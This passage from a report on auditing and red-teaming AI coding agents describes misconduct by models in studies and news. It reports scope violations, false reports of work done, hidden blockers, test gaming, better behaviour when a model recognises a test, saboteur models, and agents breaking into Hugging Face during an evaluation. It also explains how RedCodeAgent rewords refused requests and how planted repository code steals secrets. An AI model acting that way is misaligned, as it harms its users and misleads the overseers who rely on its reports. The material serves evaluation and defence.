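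Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on scores for endorsing a defective change, but the comparison between targets was unstable. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and had only the seed to work from, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok 3.4, which makes DeepSeek look easier to pressure. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. Each score comes from only twenty audits, so the reversal could be due to chance, but either result could easily have been published as a ranking.

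When GPT-5.6 was the auditor for the third behaviour, agreeing to harmful requests, its provider blocked its messages as a possible cybersecurity risk in two of the three conditions. The researchers therefore had to leave GPT-5.6 out of the analysis as an auditor.

No person checked the scores in this study. The three judges agreed moderately, with a coefficient of 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Disagreement of that size can't explain a difference between 1.3 and 9.1. The researchers advise anyone using Petri to pilot a study with several auditor models. Given these results, the developer could also use an automated auditor to find situations where agents misbehave, then save the best ones as fixed repositories and measure the rate of misbehaviour on those.

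### People working alongside auditing agents

If AI models write the scenarios, judge the results and draft the reports, people may approve whatever they receive. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a shopping assistant. The task is easier for an untrained person than reading a coding agent's trajectory, so the results may understate the problem for code.

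Seventy-one students, most with no experience of this work, spent 12 minutes looking for failures on their own and 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One helper suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted the report. With the helpers, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. However, the students judged their own success with the helpers' output on the screen, and nobody else judged the conversations. Part of the increase may therefore come from students accepting suggestions they would otherwise have doubted.

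The figures on the flagging helper only partly support this suspicion. The helper reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students kept its category for 96% of these and its severity rating for 81%. But they counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, so they can't have believed every flag. They were less careful with the reports, submitting 150 of the 160 drafts without changing a word. One student said that after writing with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

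This is a good reason for the developer's audit to hide the judge's labels from the people who check the judge. If they see only the summary and the test log, they have to form their own view instead of looking for a reason to disagree with a label such as "truthful".

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. The practitioners wanted to see how often each kind of attack had failed, since a list of successful attacks is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, and to know whether the auditing agents were up to date and how they chose their attacks. If the judge changes between two audits, that change alone may explain an apparent improvement in the coding agent, so the audit's records should include the version of every model involved.

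### Audits that changed a decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back (a scope violation). In some tests, it also did not accurately disclose what it had done (a false report).

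The model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", which is stopping before the task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may be connected to the behaviour above. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within permitted limits. With the broken exchange-rate server, for example, a lazy agent gives up on the whole task when the currency test fails, while a good one fixes the parser and reports the failure. An agent trained too hard to persist may go looking for the production password.

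OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancellation shows that audit results can stop a release, but the press accounts give no rates for GPT-6.1 and no threshold that it failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell from them how much misreporting OpenAI will tolerate.

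System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, now cover this kind of behaviour in some detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections on deception in coding, on respecting warnings, and on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal Codex sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

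*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings of the later card. GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This is close to the fault OpenAI had cited in September, so the company released a model that was worse in this respect than the one already on the market. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the shelved GPT-6.1. Developers who use GPT-6.2 should read the test log as well as the summary.

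### Counting misbehaviour in real sessions

OpenAI also audits real work, using a monitor that reads its employees' sessions with coding agents. It published counts from the monitor in March 2026, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. The monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming against the company. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system.

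If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. The monitor reported no serious cases, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious alerts at about one in 7 million sessions. If the monitor caught only a tenth of the serious cases, the limit on the cases themselves would be ten times higher, and a monitor that could not detect them at all would also have reported none.

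OpenAI's evidence is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring, but employees are more likely to notice a clumsy deletion than a skilful one. The number of reports matters too. If there were 30, the monitor could still miss up to 10% of similar incidents, by the rule of three.

The counts also apply only to the models and the kind of work they covered. In July, four months after OpenAI published them, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. These were newer models in a different setting, and the break-in was far more serious than one would have expected from the earlier record of ordinary office coding.

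### When the agent recognises the test

The main objection to behavioural audits is that an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the audit runs and always behaves well in those, but makes false claims in 5% of the rest. The audit will measure a false-claim rate of 1%, but the rate in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise, will be 5%. More audit runs would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

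Some evidence supports the premise. In Ghosh's experiment, a Claude model gamed tests much less often when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such signs are mostly remarks in a model's reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting them gives a minimum for how often models suspect one.

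One response is to make audits harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by giving a language model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asking which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose wrongly, so a rate of 50% would mean it could do no better than guess. Each audit contained a bug with an impossible test and an instruction not to change the tests.

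With ordinary Petri, the win rate, meaning how often the judge failed to pick out the audit, was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This is a large improvement, though the judge still picked out the audit about two times in three. The judge also had an advantage over an agent at work, because it could compare the two transcripts side by side.

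Realistic surroundings don't help much if the situation itself is suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. A failing currency test is routine in ordinary projects, so the developer's audit should have less of this problem than an audit for sabotage. Models can also mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues showed two Claude models real but harmful requests from users, both occasionally said that they must be in a test.

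Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target model inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code. The harness supplies its own instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

If agents were behaving well only because they recognised that they were being tested, more realistic audits should reveal more misbehaviour, but so far they haven't clearly done so. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed the tests, and a slight increase for the older Sonnet 3.7 that could be noise. Slater and colleagues found less gaming when the auditor had a real codebase. They suggest that a model may treat a toy problem as permission to take shortcuts it would avoid in a serious project, or that the codebase may have limited the auditor's ideas for a trap. An artificial audit can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. These results don't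 rule out a model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it, a possibility that Kissane and colleagues raise themselves.

Auditing real sessions avoids the problem of artificial environments, and the case for it is strongest for common faults such as false test reports. A developer could compare every summary in last month's trajectories with its test log. But real sessions don't come with matched variants that change one detail, such as whether a server works, and the most dangerous situations may never have come up. An agent may also detect that the company using it monitors its sessions, and behave differently as a result.

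Researchers can also test an audit on models with a known fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. Five models are too few to give a useful error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The experiment therefore supports using the audit on agents that misbehave openly, but evaluation awareness matters most for agents that hide their misbehaviour.

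## Red-teaming and security testing

Behavioural audits put an agent in situations like its ordinary work, but attackers keep looking for one in which it fails. An agent can also create a security problem when nobody is attacking it, by writing a program that somebody attacks later. So there are three separate questions:

1. Will the agent carry out a harmful request from the person using it?
2. Will it act on hostile material that somebody else has planted in the files it reads?
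3. Does it write insecure programs for a well-meaning user?

An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It might refuse every request for malware and still write an invoice page that shows customers each other's bills. The first two questions call for red-teaming, because a tester can play the adversary in each. The third calls for security tests, which attack the finished program.

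### The attacker and the measure of success

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. Suppose the developer of the invoicing program worries about a stranger who wants her database password. He can file a bug report that her agent will read, but he can't see her instructions or the agent's replies. A dishonest employee with access to the agent can type requests directly and rephrase them after each refusal. Testing the agent against attacks like the stranger's is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle the employee's requests.

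The most reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded is to check whether the harm occurred. The tester runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment stocked with dummy files and passwords, and afterwards checks whether the agent deleted a file or leaked a password. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the harm occurred. Judging by the agent's replies is less accurate, because an agent may agree to a harmful request and then write code that crashes, or delete a file without mentioning it.

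### RedCode and RedCodeAgent

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for coding agents built on this principle. Its larger part has 4,050 prompts that ask an agent to run something risky, covering 25 scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios, such as deleting a system file, come from earlier safety benchmarks, and 13 come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The researchers wrote 30 Python examples of each scenario, translated most of them into Bash (the command language of Linux), and then rewrote all of them as requests in plain English.

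Each prompt has its own sandbox with the files, processes and dummy websites it needs. For an operation such as deleting a file, a script checks whether the file is still in the sandbox after the agent has finished. The script records a rejection if the agent refused, an execution failure if it tried but nothing harmful happened, and an attack success if the harm occurred.

The study tested 19 agents that used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The agents refused to damage the operating system more often than they refused to run code with a subtle flaw, such as a badly seeded random number generator. They were also less likely to refuse an operation described in English than the same operation written as code.

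The smaller part of RedCode has 160 prompts for malicious software. GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of them when it answered directly, but only 30.6% when it worked as an agent that could run and revise its code. The agent also received a score from an AI judge, which may have led it to try again after refusing. Claude Opus refused nearly all the prompts in both setups. A model's refusal rate as a chatbot therefore doesn't reliably predict its refusal rate as an agent.

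A fixed list of prompts does not reproduce how a real attacker changes a request that fails. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. Its attacker is a language model with a memory of its earlier successes and several tools for rewording requests. The attacker sends a request to the target agent, receives the result of the sandbox check with the reason for any failure, and tries again. The threat model is a malicious user and an agent whose commands nobody approves.

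They compared it with plain requests on 810 test cases from RedCode's scenarios:

| Target agent | Plain request succeeded | Plain request refused | RedCodeAgent succeeded | RedCodeAgent refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| Cursor | 62.6% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 4.1% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 4.3% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |

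Measuring refusals without checking execution can overstate how often attacks succeed. MetaGPT refused only 2.5% of the plain requests, so counting every other response as a success would give a rate of over 97%. The harm took place in 25% of cases. The agent attempted the rest and failed, which is weak protection because a more capable model might succeed.

Running the generated code also exposes attacks that only look effective. When an older method called Advprompter reworded the requests to OpenCodeInterpreter, the agent refused about as often as before, but the attack success rate fell from 55% to 46%. Guo and colleagues point out that an attack on a coding agent has to produce working code as well as avoid a refusal, and the older methods were designed only to avoid refusals.

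RedCodeAgent succeeded where the plain request and every older method had failed in 82 of 810 cases on OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 on ReAct. A tester with only the older methods would have wrongly recorded about a tenth of the cases as safe. The extra search is also quick. According to Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent*, an attack took about two minutes on average, compared with 36 seconds for a plain request.

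These success rates are for agents from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better at refusing openly harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* reports on a 2026 Alan Turing Institute study in which current models refused nearly all isolated harmful requests but did not refuse when researchers tested whole working sessions.

### Hostile material in a repository

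The second question concerns attacks in which the user is the victim and the attacker never talks to the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if its user had written them. The model receives the developer's request and the files it opens in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. For example, a bug report about the invoicing program could contain a paragraph asking AI agents for the contents of a settings file.

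Repositories also contain code that runs when somebody installs or tests the project. An attacker who plants malicious code there can succeed if the agent runs it without reading it first, even if the agent ignores any instructions the attacker has written.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 real projects. The attacker can change any file in the repository, through a malicious pull request or a stolen account, but doesn't know what the user will ask for or how her machine is set up. The researchers put a secret in each sandbox, planted code that would send it to a dummy server, and counted the attack as a success if the secret arrived. A language model also read each trajectory to see if the agent had warned the user.

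They made 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request and the standing instructions. The task mattered most. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when the request was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Running the tests was also the riskiest task for the three other combinations of agent and model they tried. A person who ran those tests without reading them would also have leaked the secret.

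Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made warnings more common but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after the planted code had run. Very terse requests led to somewhat fewer successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues say in one passage that this is because the agent does less, and in another that it is because the agent explores more, so the cause is unclear.

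An agent that never opened or ran anything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent completed its task and how often a run was both safe and useful. Suppose one agent leaks the secret in 10 of 100 poisoned projects and safely finishes the task in 80, while a more cautious agent leaks it in 2 and safely finishes 50. The second agent has one-fifth the attack success rate, but a developer whose sandbox contains nothing worth stealing would be right to prefer the first.

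Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark in which a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% is lower, which suggests that some situations resist repeated attacks much better than others.

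A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. An attacker who poisons a popular package also gets an attempt at every agent that installs it. At a 3.1% success rate, the attack would succeed against about 31 of a thousand agents.

### Insecure programs without an attack

For the third question, suppose the developer asks her agent for a page where customers can view an invoice, and it writes this:

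```
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
def show_invoice(number):
    return render(find_invoice(number))
```

Suppose code written by an agent passes a functional test that logs in as a customer, opens her invoice and checks the total. A security test then logs in as a second customer and requests the first customer's invoice. The code should refuse, but it fails the test because it never checks whose invoice it is. Nobody attacked the agent to cause this flaw, and the developer will see nothing wrong when she tries the page herself.

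Security benchmarks also pair functional tests with security tests. In BaxBench (2025), models write the server side of small web applications. For each application, experts wrote functional tests and exploits, which are short programs that try to break in. Both communicate with the application over the web, so they work for any programming language. A solution counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and every exploit fails. The functional tests are necessary because an empty program would resist every attack.

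BaxBench shows an agent a blank page, but most agents work in existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features in Python projects where a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability and somebody later fixed it. They removed the feature and asked agents to write it again, without mentioning security. To validate the tests, they ran them on three versions of each project:

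- With the feature removed, both the functional and the security tests must fail.
- With the original, vulnerable feature, the functional tests must pass and the security tests must fail.
- With the fixed feature, both must pass.

People then revised any security test that depended on details of the original fix. The best agent in the study, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the features, and 79.3% of that working code was vulnerable.

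### Current models

Models have since become much better at writing working code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for six recent models. Its benchmark, LSCBench, turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks for the agent: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security.

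Researchers found that many tests in an existing collection inspected the program's text, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and required the security tests to fail.

The models wrote working programs for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but programs that were both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. The researchers also reran four of the models with one sentence added to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Dividing the secure programs by the working ones gives the share of working programs that were insecure:

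| Model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working programs insecure | The same with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 73% |

The reminder is worth adding. It barely changed how many programs worked, and it nearly doubled the number of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure. Even with the reminder, close to half of that model's working programs failed a security test.

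An agent's ordinary work should contain a smaller share of insecure code than these percentages indicate. Every LSCBench task comes from a place where a programmer made a security mistake, so the original human code would also have failed every security test. The researchers also favoured the more complicated cases. Most functions in the invoicing program offer far fewer chances to go wrong. LSCBench supports the narrower conclusion that current models usually miss a security risk when a task contains one and nobody mentions it.

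Most of the researchers work for Alibaba. Its Qwen model helped write the tests and descriptions and was also one of the models tested, but it finished in the middle of the field, so there is no sign that its role in writing them gave it an advantage. Other benchmarks give similar results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one with 105 tasks in C and C++, on which the best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

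### Which dangers the models miss

In LSCBench, the models did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were working and secure. The defence against these errors is a local check that careful programmers add anyway, such as making sure that an index falls within a list. The models did much worse when the defence depended on a rule that the description never stated. The rate was 18.3% for access control, the weakness in the invoice page, and 0.7% for programs that reveal data they should withhold. The reminder hardly helped with these data leaks.

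Testing for unstated rules may also be unfair. Competent programmers would know that customers shouldn't read each other's invoices, but they might reasonably disagree about how much detail an error message should contain. The researchers checked that the reference solution passes every test, but this doesn't show that every other sensible policy would pass, so some failures on withheld data may come from overly strict tests.

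In one attempt, Kimi K3 appeared to work carefully but missed a security flaw. The model had to rebuild a service that imports data from an uploaded archive. It read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines and ran 33 checks of its own, through which it found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the uploads with a parser in its default, unsafe setting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe setting and passed.

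Extra rounds of work by coding agents don't seem to improve security much. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the most secure solutions. *DualGauge* (2025) examined 30 failures by coding agents and found that the agents spent their extra rounds on problems such as missing imports and servers that wouldn't start, and left the security flaws in place.

Memory of public code can lower or raise test results. In the failed attempts that security experts examined, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from training, including the vulnerability. A model may also remember the later fix. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs its own tests on SusVibes tasks, and Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes agents that recalled the published patch or found a copy of it in their workspace.

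Endor Labs tested newer models in September. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score for working and secure code fell from 46.4% to 32.4% after solutions recalled from memory and other confirmed cheating were excluded. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell much less, and it ranked first. 87.2% of its solutions worked, but only 37.4% were also secure, so 57% of its working solutions were insecure. Because Endor Labs asks its agents to follow good security practice, these results are best compared with the reminder runs on LSCBench, although the tasks differ.

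### Scanners and exploits

Exploit tests take time to write, and most projects have none. Many teams instead use static analysis scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns. A scanner doesn't have to be adapted to each program and can check every pull request in minutes.

A security scanner's false alarms can far outnumber the real flaws it finds. Suppose a codebase has 2,000 places that match a risky pattern, and 10 of them are real flaws. A scanner that catches 8 of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the other places would raise about 108 alerts, about 100 of them false. A developer who has checked twenty false alerts may stop reading the rest.

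A scanner also misses flaws that have no pattern to match. The invoice page contains no dangerous command, and its flaw is a missing line. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) write that a scanner's accuracy also depends heavily on the programming language and framework. They argue that exploits raise no false alarms, because a successful exploit demonstrates the unwanted behaviour. This holds as long as everyone agrees that the behaviour is unwanted, and that is clearer for the invoices than for the error message.

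One system makes exploits cheaper to produce by using language models to invent an application, write its tests and develop exploits for it. It accepts an exploit only if the exploit succeeds against a vulnerable version of the application and fails against a patched one. A new scenario costs less than $4, and a person needs about 15 minutes to check it, compared with three hours to write one by hand.

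DryRun Security, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, published a test of three coding agents in March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a web application and a browser game, and that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun scanned the code with its own product and benefits from a high number. The article doesn't give a false alarm rate or a comparable figure for human programmers. The web application also had nine issues before the agents began, and Codex's finished version had eight.

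Some of the individual findings are more useful than the total because anyone with the code could check them. In every codebase, the agents had written rate-limiting code, which slows down password guessing, but none had connected it to the application. DryRun says that pattern-based scanners miss this kind of flaw. The claim helps DryRun sell its product, but it is plausible because the protective code is present and looks correct.

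### What failed attacks prove

Red-teaming can prove that faults exist but not that they are absent, and this is a bigger problem for it than for behavioural audits. Clean audit runs put an upper limit on the likely rate of misbehaviour in similar work, but failed attacks do not limit how often a new kind of attack might succeed, as RedCodeAgent's extra successes show. Security tests have the same weakness. When von Arx and colleagues generated new exploits for the original BaxBench applications, these matched or outdid the experts' exploits and lowered the estimated share of the models' code that was secure.

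Failed attacks are still evidence if the tester reports how much effort went into them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no general method of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. This doesn't show that either model is safe from a richer or more skilled attacker, but it is useful to a developer who is mainly worried about casual ones. The estimate can also become out of date as soon as someone publishes a cheaper method.

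Developers can get a firmer guarantee by restricting the agent's environment than by relying on its behaviour. The attack in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues needed a secret to steal and a connection to send it over. If the invoicing agent works on a machine with no production passwords and no outgoing connections, planted code can't send those passwords to anyone, however often the agent runs it. The guarantee covers only that harm, and only while the isolation holds. It doesn't protect customers from the invoice page, which becomes dangerous once the code leaves the sandbox and they start using it.

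## Human review of code and approval of actions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do inside it and whether to merge the result. In code review, a person reads a finished patch and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. In action approval, a person approves or rejects a single step, such as running a command, before the agent takes it.

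Suppose the agent fixing `parse_date` needs clean test data and asks permission to run a script called `reset_db`. The developer clicks "approve". A settings file on her machine still points to the live database, so the script deletes last month's invoices. The agent then writes a correct fix, and nothing in the patch shows that the invoices were deleted.

Code review and action approval also demand different things of a person. Wu and colleagues note that a reviewer can see the complete change and return to it later. A developer facing an approval request has to predict what the action will do, often in the middle of another task. Mistakes in review are also usually easier to undo, because a team can revert a bad merge but can't take back a password that a command has sent to a stranger.

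### What reviewers were good at before agents

Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described a process of preparation, meetings and follow-up at IBM. Most teams now use a lighter form, in which a colleague reads and comments on the diff on a web page. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this lighter form at Microsoft in 2013. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), they found that people reviewed code mainly to catch defects, but that most of their comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Two years later, "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", by other researchers at Microsoft, argued that reviews do not find deep logic errors and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

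Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. A reviewer of the patch that guesses the order of day and month might not think of 3 April. But if she asked the colleague who wrote it, "Why do you try the month first?", his answer would probably expose the problem. Much of the benefit of review came from such conversations, and a count of defects found would not measure it.

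### What changes when the author is an agent

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines what programmers have written publicly about agents and code review. The researchers gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones. They then connected the claims by hand into a map of 67 proposed causes and effects, which they present as a theory for others to test. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write more than their share of such material, so the number of people who make a claim is weak evidence of whether it is true.

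Discussions of human review most often start with the volume of code. When more pull requests arrive and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer either looks less closely or spends more of the week reviewing, and many say the extra reviewing wears them out.

Agents' code is also hard to review because it is usually tidy even where it is wrong. In a person's code, clumsy names and messy formatting are a rough sign of hurried work, so they help a reviewer decide where to look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty with large or multi-file changes.

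When an agent writes the code, reviewers also have no colleague to ask about the design. They can ask the agent, but it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the work. Agarwal and colleagues describe reviewers who have to work out the purpose of a change before they can judge it, and who sometimes can't.

The explanation an agent supplies with its patch can make review less reliable. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call this problem rationale-anchored review in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Suppose the agent writes, "Adds support for European dates by falling back to day-first order when month-first order fails." The reviewer confirms that the code does this but doesn't question the plan itself, which is where the fault lies. Carlucci and colleagues expect even careful reviewers with plenty of time to make this mistake. People's descriptions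 of their own code can mislead reviewers in the same way, and nobody has measured how much stronger the effect is with agents. Reading the request and the diff before the description would be an easy precaution.

Some of these effects may reinforce themselves. Reviewers learn a codebase by reading changes closely, so a team that skims changes for a year may become less able to review them. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for the resulting gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand. The map also includes an opposing effect, in which reviewers who have seen agents produce different answers to the same request become more suspicious and read more closely.

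### Approving actions without reading them

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who said they reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve agents' actions without close review. The survey asked 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest.

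The difference between 61% and 67% could easily be chance, and the sample is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. It does show that many developers who review code carefully do not take the same care when approving actions. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

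Respondents described their own habits and aren't a representative sample of developers. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable, and 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States. The researchers also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, so the 61% figure doesn't measure how many developers behave recklessly.

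Developers get careless about approving requests because almost all of the requests are safe. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, the developer will see about one dangerous request a month among some 2,000 safe ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and that users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue.

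Many users turn off the agent's requests for approval. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code use. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have had 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes people who stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks unusual.

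Growing trust may not be the whole explanation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may just take time to change the setting. People who dislike the tool also stop using it long before their 750th session. And a user who approves each step can refuse one without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

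Watching an agent and interrupting it works for slow mistakes. A developer has several minutes to notice that the agent has started to rewrite the whole invoicing module, but only about a second to stop it from running `reset_db`. Consistent with this, about 65% of developers told Wu and colleagues that they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

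Developers also differ widely in how much freedom they give an agent, whatever the task. In the survey, differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as writing documentation and handling security, accounted for only 2%. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on permissions. They suggest allowing low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting others entirely, which would leave developers fewer requests to read. They also want each request to show what the action will change. For `reset_db`, the request would have named the live database.

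### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 months of records from one software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 from before the order. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to adopting and continuing to use the tools.

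The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The changes were longer, too. The median pull request went from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
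| A human approval and no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

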